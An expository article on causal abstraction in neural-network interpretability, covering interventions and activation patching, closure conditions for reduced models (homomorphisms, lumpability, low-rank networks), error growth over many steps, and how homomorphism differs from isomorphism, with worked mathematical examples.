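# Causal abstraction: interpreting neural networks with simpler models

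## States, interventions and simpler models of a network

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple model correctly describes the inner workings of a complicated system. Researchers have applied it to weather patterns, human brains and artificial neural networks. A network may contain billions of interacting numbers, while the model someone proposes for it may have three or four variables with plain meanings, such as "the first two shapes match". The theory defines how the small model must correspond to the network, beyond giving the same answers, to count as a description of how the network works.

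Neural networks suit this kind of study unusually well because an experimenter can read every internal number during a run, overwrite any of them and let the rest of the computation continue. Nobody can do this with a brain or an economy. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue that even if scientists had this kind of access to a mind, they would still have most of the explaining to do, because a person could not understand a complete record of the small parts.

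### Activations, layers and steps

A neural network turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers through a series of arithmetic steps. Each unit in the network holds one of the numbers computed along the way, called an activation. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer computes its activations from those of the previous layer, using weights that are learned in training and stay fixed while the network runs.

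The *state* of a network is the set of all its activation values at one layer or step. A *state transition* is the change from one state to the next, given the current state and any new input. Depending on the kind of network, the next state is the one at the next layer or the next step.

In a feedforward network the next state is the next layer. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write this as

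$$a^{(0)} = x, \qquad a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)}), \qquad y = a^{(L)},$$

where $x$ is the input, $a^{(l)}$ the activations at layer $l$, and $y$ the output after the last layer, $L$. The whole input arrives at the start, and every layer has its own function $f^{(l)}$.

Transformers, the networks behind ChatGPT and Claude, follow the same pattern with one complication. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a separate list of activations for each. An operation called attention carries information from one token's list to another's, so a single list does not determine what it will itself become at the next layer. For this reason Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, treat the lists for the entire token sequence at a given layer as the state. Each layer then adds to what is already there. In the notation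 of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*,

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_l(h_{l-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_l(h'_l),$$

where $h'_l$ is the running total once attention has added its part, and the MLP is a small feedforward network that works on each token separately. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) The running total goes by the name of the residual stream.

A transformer that generates text steps through its layers, then appends a new token to its input and runs all the layers again. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) treats these two kinds of steps as separate clocks. The layer clock runs for between 6 and about 100 steps and then stops. On the other clock, the state is the whole text so far, which grows with each step. Most work on causal abstraction in transformers concerns the layer clock.

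A recurrent network reads its input one symbol at a time and uses the same function at every step:

$$h_t = f_h(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y_t = f_y(h_t).$$

Here $h_t$ is the state after step $t$, $x_t$ the symbol that arrives at that step, and $y_t$ the output. van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, train a recurrent network of 100 units to report whether the number of ones it has read so far is odd or even. Its state is 100 real numbers. A machine with just two states does the same job: it switches state whenever it reads a one and stays put whenever it reads a zero. That machine is a *simpler model* of the network, meaning a model with fewer variables or fewer possible values that someone proposes as a description of it. (Much of the literature says "high-level model".)

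### A circuit with three gates

A *causal model* is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of other variables. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces the idea to the American biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. A neural network fits this definition, with its units as the variables and its arithmetic as the rules. So does a small logical circuit, which is why causal abstraction can compare the two.

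One such circuit serves as a standard example in this literature. It has four inputs, $A_1$ to $A_4$, each 0 or 1. Write $E(a,b)$ for the function that gives 1 when $a$ and $b$ are equal and 0 when they differ. The circuit has three gates:

$$B_1 = E(A_1, A_2), \qquad B_2 = E(A_3, A_4), \qquad C = E(B_1, B_2).$$

The first gate tests whether the first pair match, the second does the same for the second pair, and the third tests whether the two results are the same. Psychologists have long given children and animals a version of this task, with pairs of shapes or faces instead of zeros and ones, because it requires recognising a relation between relations.

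For the input (0, 0, 1, 1), the first two values match, so $B_1 = 1$, and the last two match, so $B_2 = 1$. Because $B_1$ and $B_2$ are equal, the output is $C = 1$.

An *intervention* overrides the rule of a variable, for instance by fixing its value, and runs the rest of the model as usual. For example, we can keep the input (0, 0, 1, 1) and fix $B_2$ at 0, although it would normally be 1 because $A_3$ and $A_4$ are equal. $B_1$ is still 1, so the last gate compares 1 with 0 and the output becomes $C = 0$. Changing $A_4$ would also set $B_2$ to 0, but the intervention does so without changing the input.

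The meaning of "fix $B_2$ at 0" is obvious in a circuit but not in a trained network, where the counterpart of $B_2$ may be a pattern across dozens of units, and nobody knows in advance which pattern represents "these two differ". An *interchange intervention* avoids this problem by using the pattern from another run. The experimenter runs the network on a source input and records the activations in a chosen place, then runs it on a base input and replaces the activations there with the recorded ones. Many researchers call this activation patching.

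Suppose the circuit's base input is (0, 0, 1, 1), as before, and its source input is (0, 1, 1, 0). In the source run both pairs differ, so $B_1 = 0$, $B_2 = 0$ and $C = 1$. If we copy the source's $B_2$ into the base run, $B_1$ keeps its base value of 1 and $B_2$ becomes 0, so $C = 0$, although both runs output 1 without the intervention. If a network also outputs 0 when the experimenter swaps the corresponding activations, it is not simply repeating the output of either run. Each copied value is produced by some real input, but there may be no input that produces it together with the other values in the base run.

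All of this assumes that the experimenter knows where in the network to look. Individual units often respond to several unrelated things, and a variable such as $B_2$ seldom has its own unit, so most searches rely on a guess about how the network encodes the variable. The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that networks encode concepts in linear subspaces of their activations. In the simplest case the subspace is a single direction, and how far a state extends along it measures how strongly the concept is present. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis from a weak one. The strong form covers every feature a network uses, and circular encodings of the days of the week contradict it. The weak form covers only some features and is very hard to refute.

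### Fewer variables, or fewer values

A model can be simpler than a network in two quite different respects, and a network small enough to check by hand shows both. Geiger and colleagues construct one with thirteen units, each of which can take any real value: four inputs, two rows of four hidden units, and an output. They choose the weights so that the network solves the pair-matching task. The first two hidden units compute

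$$\max(0,\ x_1 - x_2) \quad\text{and}\quad \max(0,\ x_2 - x_1).$$

With inputs 3 and 1, the two activations are 2 and 0. When the inputs are equal, both are 0. So the two units have the same activation exactly when the first two inputs match, and together they correspond to the gate $B_1$. The next two units correspond to $B_2$ in the same way. The second hidden row has no counterpart in the circuit.

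Three operations reduce the thirteen units to the circuit's seven variables. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines them in general form. The first drops variables, here the second hidden row, and connects what came before them directly to what came after. The second merges several variables into one, as with the pair of units behind $B_1$. The third merges values, so that the pairs (2, 0), (5, 0) and (0, 1) all become the single value "different".

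Merging variables does not by itself discard any detail, because the merged variable's value, such as (2, 0), records the value of each original variable. A single variable could describe an entire network if its value were the complete state, but this would make the network no easier to understand. The number of variables is therefore a poor measure of how much a model simplifies. The loss of detail, and most of the gain in understanding, comes from dropping variables and merging values.

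A coarser set of values can also make an explanation more accurate. *Causal Abstraction* uses an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a trainer teaches a bird to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson suggests that it would not have pecked at a scarlet one, which is false. The coarser term "red" avoids this false suggestion. The two-state machine for counting ones is about as coarse as a model can be, with one variable that takes two values in place of 100 real numbers.

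### Outputs, transitions and interventions

Suppose someone proposes the three-gate circuit as a simpler model of a network that solves the task. The circuit might get three different things right.

The simpler model might predict the network's *outputs*. Barez and colleagues call this evidence behavioural, since it ignores what happens inside the network. But circuits that work differently can produce the same outputs. A rival circuit could compare $A_1$ with $A_3$ and $A_2$ with $A_4$, then check whether the two results agree. It would give the same output as the original on all sixteen inputs, because each circuit outputs 1 exactly when the number of ones among the inputs is even. Yet on (0, 0, 1, 1), both inner gates are 1 in the original and 0 in the rival. No amount of input-output testing could show which circuit, if either, resembles the network internally.

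A simpler model might also predict the network's *inner transitions*. Testing this requires a state map, a function that assigns a state of the simpler model to each network state. At each step, the simpler model's own rule should produce the state that the map assigns to the network's next state. If this holds for every state and input, the map is a homomorphism. A homomorphism can exist only if the simpler model has closure, meaning that its next state never depends on detail the map discards. This test is much stricter than matching outputs, and it can rule out the rival circuit once the experimenter has chosen how to read the intermediate results.

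A simpler model can match a network's states without correctly predicting the effects of *interventions*, as another example from *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* shows. The network has two inner units. $D_1$ tests whether $A_1$ equals $A_2$, while $D_2$ computes the final answer from all four inputs, and the output copies $D_2$. To interpret this network as the three-gate circuit, we can read $B_1$ directly off $D_1$ and take $B_2$ to be whether $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal. Both readings are correct on all sixteen inputs, and the output follows from them by the circuit's rule, $C = E(B_1, B_2)$.

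Suppose we override $D_1$ with the wrong value. If this changes only $B_1$, the circuit predicts that the output will flip. But the output doesn't change, because nothing downstream uses $D_1$. The values we read for $B_1$ and $B_2$ both depend on $D_1$, so the override changes both, and no change to a single unit changes $B_1$ alone. Geiger and colleagues do find a more elaborate operation that sets $B_1$ by replacing the rules of both units together. Whether such operations should count is one of the main disputes about the theory.

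The gap also exists outside toy circuits. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a general result that, for almost all causal models, data from undisturbed runs do not determine what would happen under intervention. Joshi and colleagues describe how this can lead to wrong conclusions about language models. The activations at some layer may predict very well whether a model will refuse a request. That supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, since some earlier concept could be causing both the activations and the refusal. Lee and colleagues find the same mistake in research on linear representations, which often treats evidence that information is present in a state as evidence that later layers use it.

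Experimenters can perform interventions directly on a network. They usually use interchange interventions, which include ordinary output testing as a special case. When the base and source inputs are the same, the swap changes nothing, so the test only compares outputs. A simpler model is a causal abstraction of the network when it matches the network's outputs and also predicts the effects of a specified set of interventions on it. The set must be specified because a model can correctly predict the effects of the interventions tested but fail on others.

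A simpler model of a network may predict the network's outputs, the transitions between its internal states, or the effects of interventions on it. People who say that a network "implements" or "uses" a small algorithm do not always make clear which of these predictions they have tested. For any proposed model, we therefore have to ask which of them hold and what follows about the network if they do.

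## When fewer variables are enough to predict the next state

A simpler model that correctly predicts a network's inner transitions can run without the network. Once we have read the model's starting state from the network, the model's rule and the incoming inputs determine every later state. This works only if the detail the model leaves out never affects the variables it keeps, and there is an exact test for this condition.

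### The condition for a reduced rule

Let $x$ be the state of a network, $u$ the input that arrives at the current step, and $x' = F(x,u)$ the next state. Let $p$ be a state map onto the states of a simpler model. In symbols, the map is a homomorphism if the simpler model has a rule $f$ such that

$$p(F(x,u)) = f(p(x),u)$$

for every state and every input. On the left we step and then map, and on the right we map and then step. If the two sides always agree for one step, they also agree for any number of steps, since the simpler model starts each step from the correct state. In a feedforward network each layer can have its own $F$ and its own map, and the equation then links one layer to the next.

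Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2016), in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*, apply the same equation to populations of neurons and to simulated societies. They count a set of coarse variables as a "level" of a system only if the variables' current values are enough to predict their next values, at least approximately.

For a given $F$ and $p$, a rule $f$ exists exactly when

$$p(x) = p(y) \quad\text{implies}\quad p(F(x,u)) = p(F(y,u)) \text{ for every } u.$$

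In words, any two states with the same image must have successors with the same image, whatever the input.

To prove this, first suppose that $f$ exists and that $p(x) = p(y)$. Then $p(F(x,u)) = f(p(x),u) = f(p(y),u) = p(F(y,u))$, so the condition holds. Now suppose that the condition holds. For each state $z$ of the simpler model, pick any network state $x$ with $p(x) = z$ and define $f(z,u)$ as $p(F(x,u))$. By the condition, every such $x$ gives the same value, so $f$ is well defined. It satisfies the equation by construction and is the only rule that does.

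The condition doesn't involve $f$, so we can test a choice of variables before anyone has proposed a rule for them. If even one pair of states has the same image but successors with different images, no such rule exists, however complicated.

Closure alone does not make a model useful. A map that sends every network state to the same value always satisfies closure, but the resulting model predicts nothing. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) excludes this case from its account of neural computation for that reason. If the simpler model is also supposed to predict the network's output, states that the map sends to the same value must also give the same output.

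### A counter modulo 4

A counter has the states 0, 1, 2 and 3. At each step it receives a 0 or a 1 and adds it to its state, going back to 0 after 3, so $F(x,u) = x + u$, modulo 4.

Suppose we only keep track of whether the total is even or odd. The states 0 and 2 now have the same image, and so do 1 and 3. Input 1 moves 0 and 2 to 1 and 3, which are both odd, and moves 1 and 3 to 2 and 0, which are both even. Input 0 leaves every state unchanged. The condition therefore holds, and the reduced rule is $f(z,u) = z + u$, modulo 2. This is the two-state machine for counting ones from the previous section.

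Suppose we instead track whether the total is low (0 or 1) or high (2 or 3). This grouping also has two groups of two states, but it fails. On input 1, state 0 moves to 1, which is low, and state 1 moves to 2, which is high. If we know only that the total is low, we can't predict whether the next total will be low or high. Testing only on input 0 would miss this, so the condition has to cover every input.

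There are 15 ways to sort four states into groups, and only three are closed under this counter. One puts all the states together and another keeps them all apart, so neither is useful. The third groups the states by parity. A counter modulo 5 has 52 groupings, but only the two useless ones are closed, so it has no simpler model of this kind.

If the input is always 1, the low/high readings run low, low, high, high, and then repeat, so the last two readings determine the next one. But a model that stores two readings has four possible states, as many as the counter itself. Someone who looks only at the current reading will see it change half the time, as if at random, although the counter is deterministic. More generally, according to Atay and colleagues, when closure fails, the reduced description may need a memory of its own past, or it may become random even though the full system isn't.

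### Weighted sums in a linear system

Most of the variables that researchers look for in neural networks are weighted sums of activations, so the linear case matters a great deal. Let $x' = Wx$, where $W$ is a matrix of weights, and let the reduced variables be $z = Px$, where $P$ has fewer rows than columns. Then $z$ is closed exactly when

$$PW = AP$$

for some matrix $A$. If such an $A$ exists, then $z' = PWx = APx = Az$, and $A$ is the reduced rule. Conversely, suppose that $z$ is closed. Any $x$ with $Px = 0$ has the same image as the zero state, so its successor must also have the same image as the successor of zero, which is zero. So $PWx = 0$ whenever $Px = 0$, and by a standard fact of linear algebra this means that $PW$ equals $AP$ for some $A$.

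Adding a state with $Px = 0$ to $x$ leaves $z$ unchanged, so these states are the detail that $P$ discards. Closure means that $W$ maps every discarded state to a state that $P$ also discards. Kabernik (2018), in *Quantum Coarse-Graining, Symmetries and Reducibility of Dynamics*, proves the same result for random systems that evolve in continuous time. An external input added as a term $Bu$ doesn't change the condition, because $z' = Az + PBu$ still depends only on $z$ and $u$.

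Take two units and keep only their sum, so $P = [1, 1]$. With

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

we get $PW = [0.8, 0.8] = 0.8P$, so $z' = 0.8z$. The sum shrinks by a fifth at each step, however the two units share it. With

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.3 \\ 0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

we get $PW = [0.7, 0.9]$, which is not a multiple of $[1, 1]$. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have sum 1, but their successors have sums 0.7 and 0.9.

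The plain sum is not closed under this $W$, but a different weighted sum gives an exact one-variable model. The variable $z = 2x_1 + 3x_2$ has weights $P = [2, 3]$, and $PW = [1.6, 2.4] = 0.8P$, so again $z' = 0.8z$. In general, a single weighted sum is closed exactly when its weights form a left eigenvector of $W$, a row vector that $W$ only rescales.

Closure is harder to get when units are nonlinear. Suppose that two units hold the values 1 and −1, and that at the next step each takes the average of $\max(0, x_1)$ and $\max(0, x_2)$. The average of the two units goes from 0 to 0.5. If both units had started at 0, their average would have stayed at 0, so the current average isn't enough to predict the next one. Atay and colleagues describe widely used models of brain regions that ignore this problem. Those models assume that applying the nonlinear function to the average gives the same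 result as applying it to each neuron and then averaging. This is true if all the neurons in a population have the same value, but it is false in general.

Exact closure is still possible if the nonlinearity depends only on the variable we keep. *Characterization of Exact Lumpability for Vector Fields on Smooth Manifolds* (2016) gives an example in which any number of variables follow $dx_i/dt = x_i(1 - y)$, with $y = \sum_j a_j x_j$. Multiplying each equation by $a_i$ and adding them gives $dy/dt = y(1-y)$, which depends only on $y$.

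### Recurrent networks with low-rank weights

The same idea gives an exact result for a large class of neural networks. Consider a recurrent network of $n$ units with the update

$$h' = s(MN^\top h + Bu),$$

where $s$ applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately, and $M$ and $N$ each have $n$ rows and $r$ columns. The recurrent weights $MN^\top$ then have rank $r$ (or less). The current state can affect the next one only through the $r$ numbers $k = N^\top h$. If we put $k$ into the update, we get

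$$h' = s(Mk + Bu), \qquad\text{and so}\qquad k' = N^\top s(Mk + Bu).$$

The right-hand side contains no $h$, so $k$ is closed for every network state, input and choice of $s$. Two states with the same $k$ also have identical successors, unit for unit, which is more than closure requires. In a network with 100 units and rank 2, two numbers are enough to predict everything the network will do from the next step on.

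A low rank reduces the number of variables, but the rule for $k'$ still involves all $n$ units and may be no simpler. According to *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, low-rank networks of a closely related kind can approximate any dynamical system in $r$ variables if they have enough units. The rank therefore gives the number of variables to look for, but almost no information about what the network does with them.

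The exact form of the update matters too. Neuroscientists often use a network in which activity leaks away over time and the nonlinearity comes before the weights:

$$\tau \frac{dr}{dt} = -r + MN^\top \tanh(r).$$

(I.e. without inputs; here $r$ is the network's state and $\tau$ sets how fast activity decays.) We can split the state into a part that combines the columns of $M$ and a part at right angles to them, $r = M\kappa + r_\perp$. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* gives the resulting equations:

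$$\tau \frac{d\kappa}{dt} = -\kappa + N^\top \tanh(M\kappa + r_\perp), \qquad \tau \frac{dr_\perp}{dt} = -r_\perp.$$

The first equation contains $r_\perp$, so $\kappa$ is not closed on all states. It is closed on the states with $r_\perp = 0$, and a network that starts in one of these states stays among them. From any other starting state, $r_\perp$ decays exponentially, to less than 1% of its original size after five time constants. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) assumes that the starting state lies in the span of the columns of $M$, so that $r_\perp$ starts at zero.

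A closed set of variables may also be too small to determine the output. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) analyses a linear network with rank-1 weights and a single input. One variable is enough for closure, but the output is a different weighted sum of the units. The analysis therefore uses two variables, which together recover the whole state if the network starts from zero.

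Weight matrices rarely have exactly low rank unless someone designed them that way. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, added a random part to low-rank weights and still found low-dimensional dynamics. But according to *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* (2020), a full-rank random part prevents us from writing the dynamics directly as a low-dimensional system. Training can lower the effective rank by itself. In the networks of *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026), it fell to between about 2 and 4.

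### Random transitions

Some networks, such as the Hopfield network, update at random. This classic model of memory stores patterns in the connections between neurons. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) shows that it has a closed description with one variable per stored pattern, the overlap between that pattern and the current activity. The low-rank argument applies again because the weights are built from the patterns, so each neuron's input depends on the current state only through the overlaps. But here the overlaps determine probabilities, so the definition of closure has to change.

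A Markov chain is a system whose current state determines the probability of each possible next state. For such a chain, the condition is called strong lumpability, and it requires any two states in the same group to have the same total probability of moving to each group. *Dynamical Packaging Systems* (2026) states that this condition holds if and only if one reduced chain is correct for every starting distribution. Like the deterministic proof above, the proof in *Open Systems* (2020) picks any state from a group and uses it to define the reduced rule.

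Atay and colleagues illustrate this with a textbook model of the weather in the Land of Oz. With rows for today, columns for tomorrow, and the order sun, rain, snow, the probabilities are

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1/2 & 1/2 \\ 1/4 & 1/2 & 1/4 \\ 1/4 & 1/4 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

We can merge rain and snow into "bad weather" because sun follows each with probability 1/4. In the reduced chain, bad weather always follows sun, and sun follows bad weather with probability 1/4. Merging sun and rain fails because snow follows sun with probability 1/2 but follows rain with probability 1/4.

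Rain and snow are interchangeable in this matrix. Symmetry of this kind always produces a lumpable grouping, but a grouping can be lumpable without it. Kabernik constructs a random walk on six points in which the individual rates between two groups can all differ while the totals agree. Changing a single rate elsewhere in the walk then destroys closure.

A chain is *weakly lumpable* if the reduced process is a Markov chain for at least one starting distribution. Rosas and colleagues give an example with four states:

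$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Let group A contain states 1 and 2, and group B states 3 and 4. State 1 always leads to A and state 2 always leads to B, so strong lumpability fails. But if all four states are equally likely at the start, the sequence of groups has the same probabilities as a series of fair coin flips. Whatever groups have come up so far, the two states in the current group remain equally likely, and one leads to A while the other leads to B. *Weak lumping of left-invariant random walks on left cosets of finite groups* (2024) calls this exact lumping, in which the proportions within each group stay fixed.

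Someone who knew the underlying state could predict the next group with certainty. But an observer who sees only the groups would conclude that a fair coin is a complete model, and no amount of data on the groups could prove otherwise.

### Three notions of closure

Rosas and colleagues use this gap to distinguish several possible meanings of "a self-contained description". They compare a full system with a reduced variable computed from it.

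*Informational closure* holds if knowing the system's full history doesn't improve predictions of the reduced variable's future beyond what the variable's own history allows. The coin-flip example isn't informationally closed, because the underlying state adds one full bit of information about the next group.

A reduced variable has *causal closure* if its own history shows every difference in the system's full history that matters to the variable's future. To check this, we group the full histories into classes that give the same probabilities for the variable's future, then group the variable's own histories in the same way. Causal closure holds if the two sets of classes match one to one. Rosas and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to informational closure. They add that the word "causal" is justified only if we observe the whole system and its transition probabilities stay the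 same under intervention. Otherwise, the classes are just the best available predictors.

*Computational closure* compares the smallest machine that predicts the system's future from the system's past with the smallest machine that predicts the reduced variable's future from the variable's own past. It holds if we can get the variable's machine by merging states of the system's machine. For variables that depend only on the system's current state, causal closure implies computational closure, but the converse is false. The coin-flip example is trivially computationally closed because a fair coin needs a machine with only one state, which we can get from any machine by merging all its states.

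Unlike the homomorphism condition, these definitions allow predictions based on the reduced variable's whole past. The low/high grouping of the modulo-4 counter is therefore informationally closed when the counter advances at every step, even though the current reading alone doesn't determine the next. I think of the homomorphism condition as the more demanding standard for a simpler model, because the model's state must include any memory it needs.

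### Why most groupings fail

Lumpability is "the exception and not the rule", as Rosas and colleagues put it, and counting equations shows why. A chain with three states has six free transition probabilities. Merging states $a$ and $b$ works only if both have exactly the same probability of moving to $c$. That is one equation, and six numbers picked at random have no chance of satisfying it exactly. With $n$ states in $m$ groups there are $(n-m)(m-1)$ such equations, so sorting 100 states into 10 groups requires 810 exact coincidences. Bernhard Geiger (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Reduction of Markov Chains*, gives the general result: for any fixed grouping, the lumpable chains form a set of measure zero. (Bernhard Geiger is also the second author of the paper by Rosas and colleagues. The Geiger of the previous section is a different researcher.)

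This result is less discouraging than it sounds because it applies to a fixed grouping and a randomly chosen chain. A researcher has one particular chain and can choose among all its groupings, and even ten states can be grouped in 115,975 ways. *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability* (2012) makes a similar point and mentions a model of letter sequences in text that allowed lossless compression. Trained networks also aren't random, and training may well produce the regularities that closure needs. Still, a grouping isn't necessarily closed just because its groups have sensible names.

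When a grouping is too coarse to predict the next state, a finer one may work. Atay and colleagues consider 100 agents who hold one of two opinions and copy each other at random. If every pair is equally likely to interact, the number of agents with the first opinion is enough to predict the probabilities of its next value. If the agents form two communities of 50 and interact mostly within their own community, this total is no longer enough, because the probabilities also depend on how the agents with that opinion are split between the communities. Counting them separately in each community solves the problem. The finer model has 51 × 51 = 2,601 states, compared with 101 for the total and $2^{100}$ for the full system.

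The other option is to keep the coarse variables and add memory. *Stochastic lumping analysis for linear kinetics* (2015) describes how the reduced equation gains a term that depends on the past. If that term is small, we can drop it and accept an approximate model.

### Small errors over many steps

An approximate model that is accurate for one step may still be useless after fifty. Suppose that the reduced rule $f$ has an error of at most $e$ in a single step, meaning that $p(F(x,u))$ and $f(p(x),u)$ are at most $e$ apart. Suppose also that $f$ stretches distances by at most a factor $L$, so that two reduced states a distance $d$ apart have successors at most $Ld$ apart.

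Start the simpler model in the correct state and let $d_n$ be its error after $n$ steps. At the next step there are two sources of error. The rule adds up to $e$ of its own, and it also stretches the existing error to at most $Ld_n$. So $d_{n+1} \le e + Ld_n$, and since $d_0 = 0$,

$$d_n \le e\,(1 + L + L^2 + \cdots + L^{n-1}).$$

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) prove a bound of this form for random transitions in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They measure the distance between two probability distributions by how far probability must move to turn one into the other.

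The growth of the error bound depends on whether $L$ is below, equal to, or above 1. Suppose the one-step error is $e = 0.01$. With $L = 0.9$, the sum never exceeds 10, so the error stays below 0.1 at every step. With $L = 1$, the bound grows linearly and reaches 0.5 after 50 steps. With $L = 1.1$, it reaches about 11.6 after 50 steps, more than a thousand times the one-step error.

The bound describes the worst case, and errors that point in different directions can partly cancel. But the error can also reach the bound. If the true variable follows $z' = 1.1z + 0.01$ and the model uses $z' = 1.1z$, the error after 50 steps equals the bound, 11.6. The bound also depends strongly on the number of steps. With the same $e$ and $L$, it is about 0.21 for a network with 12 layers and almost 1,400 for one with 100 layers.

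A simpler model's reported accuracy reflects only $e$ if the experimenter re-reads the network's true state before every prediction. To find out whether errors build up, the experimenter has to run the simpler model on its own predictions. Errors can also build up when people plan with learned models, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists short runs among the usual remedies.

A model with a few discrete states behaves differently, because it is either right or wrong at each step. If the parity machine makes one mistake, its answers stay wrong until a second mistake cancels the first.

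### Visited states and all states

So far the condition has covered every possible state, but an experimenter observes only the states that a network visits on the inputs it receives. Atay and colleagues define the closure error as the largest one-step error over "some subset of states of interest", which makes the choice of states explicit. Adding states to the subset cannot reduce the error.

The matrix for which the plain sum failed shows how much this can matter. With

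$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.3 \\ 0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix},$$

the state (1, 1) moves to (0.8, 0.8), then to (0.64, 0.64), and so on. As long as the two units are equal, they stay equal, and their sum obeys $z' = 0.8z$ exactly. Most other starting points lead towards this line as well, since differences between the units die out faster than the sum does. An experimenter who skipped the first few steps would find that $z' = 0.8z$ fits the data almost perfectly and would probably conclude that the sum is closed.

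If we now set the units to (2, 0) by hand, their sum is 2, the same as for (1, 1), so the model predicts 1.6 and then 1.28. The network gives 1.4 and then 1.06. The units soon become nearly equal again, but the prediction stays about 25% too high. The variable $2x_1 + 3x_2$ avoids this error because it is closed on all states. When the units are equal, it is 2.5 times the plain sum, so we couldn't choose between the two variables by observing only undisturbed runs in which the units stay equal.

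Closure is also hard to test from samples when states consist of real numbers. The condition compares states that have the same image, and a finite sample may contain no two such states. If every recorded state has its own image, the map passes automatically, because a lookup table can serve as the reduced rule. A proper test needs pairs of states that agree on the kept variables but differ in the discarded detail, and the most reliable way to get them is to change the network's state directly.

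## How a homomorphism differs from an isomorphism

A homomorphism can discard almost all the information about a network's state, and the simpler model can still predict the remaining information exactly. Isomorphism is a much stronger relation and supports different conclusions about the network, but people often call a network "isomorphic" to the simpler model when the match is only a homomorphism.

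### A state map with an inverse

An *isomorphism* is a homomorphism that maps the network's states one-to-one onto the simpler model's states and whose inverse also preserves transitions. Each state of the model then corresponds to exactly one state of the network, so two finite systems can be isomorphic only if they have the same number of states.

For a deterministic machine, the condition on the inverse holds automatically. If $p(F(x,u)) = f(p(x),u)$ and $p$ has an inverse, we can write $x = p^{-1}(z)$ and apply $p^{-1}$ to both sides, which gives

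$$F(p^{-1}(z),u) = p^{-1}(f(z,u)).$$

When a state can have several possible successors, we also need to require that an isomorphism's inverse preserves every move. Suppose one system can only move from $a$ to $b$, while another can move from $a$ to $b$ or stay at $a$. Matching $a$ with $a$ and $b$ with $b$ preserves every move of the smaller system, but the inverse doesn't preserve the larger system's move from $a$ to itself, because the smaller system can't stay at $a$.

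A counter modulo 4 that counts up is isomorphic to one that counts down. The map sends 0 to 0, 1 to 3, 2 to 2 and 3 to 1, so adding 1 in the first counter always corresponds to subtracting 1 in the second. Anything we prove about one counter translates into a fact about the other.

An isomorphic description can still be easier to understand. Take the two-unit network from the previous section, in which $2x_1 + 3x_2$ was closed but the plain sum was not. If we keep both $z_1 = 2x_1 + 3x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$, the dynamics become

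$$z_1' = 0.8z_1, \qquad z_2' = 0.3z_2.$$

The two variables no longer affect each other, and we can recover the original units from $x_1 = (z_1 + 3z_2)/5$ and $x_2 = (z_1 - 2z_2)/5$. If we drop $z_2$, we are left with a homomorphism.

Counting states is less useful when the states consist of real numbers, because even single real numbers can be matched one-to-one with lists of 100 real numbers. Such maps can't be continuous in both directions, so a tiny measurement error could greatly change the result. For networks, it makes more sense to compare the states an experimenter can distinguish.

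### The network with its states grouped

Every homomorphism onto a simpler model groups the network states that map to the same state of that model, then renames the groups. Closure guarantees that the groups have their own transition rule, and the renaming is one-to-one, so the simpler model is isomorphic to the network with its states grouped. Mathematicians call this grouped network a quotient of the original.

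A 100-unit network with thousands of distinguishable states can't be isomorphic to a two-state machine. Someone who reports such an isomorphism usually means that the network's states fall into two groups that behave like the machine's two states. That claim may be true and important, but it doesn't describe what happens within each group.

### Two counters with one parity machine

A counter modulo 6 works like the counter modulo 4, except that it returns to 0 after 5. Both map onto the two-state parity machine. The two counters aren't isomorphic, since one has four states and the other six, and neither is a simpler model of the other.

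To prove this, suppose that some map from the modulo-6 counter to the modulo-4 counter preserved transitions, with both counters receiving the same inputs. Six ones return the modulo-6 counter to its starting state, so they would also have to return the modulo-4 counter to its starting state. But six ones move the modulo-4 counter forward by 2. A map in the opposite direction fails too, because four ones return the modulo-4 counter to its starting state but move the modulo-6 counter forward by 4.

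The table compares all three machines, each started at 0.

| Question | Parity machine | Modulo 4 | Modulo 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the state odd after seven ones? | yes | yes | yes |
| If we set the state to an even value and add a one, does it become odd? | yes | yes | yes |
| Can an odd number of ones bring it back to its start? | no | no | no |
| Do two ones bring it back? | yes | no | no |
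| Do four ones bring it back? | yes | yes | no |
| Do six ones bring it back? | yes | no | yes |

We can use the parity machine to answer any question about parity correctly. We can also use it to show that two runs end in different states, because states with different images must be different. We can't use it to show that two runs end in the same state, so its answers in the last three rows are unreliable. With an isomorphism, we could tell from the images whether two runs end in the same state or in different ones.

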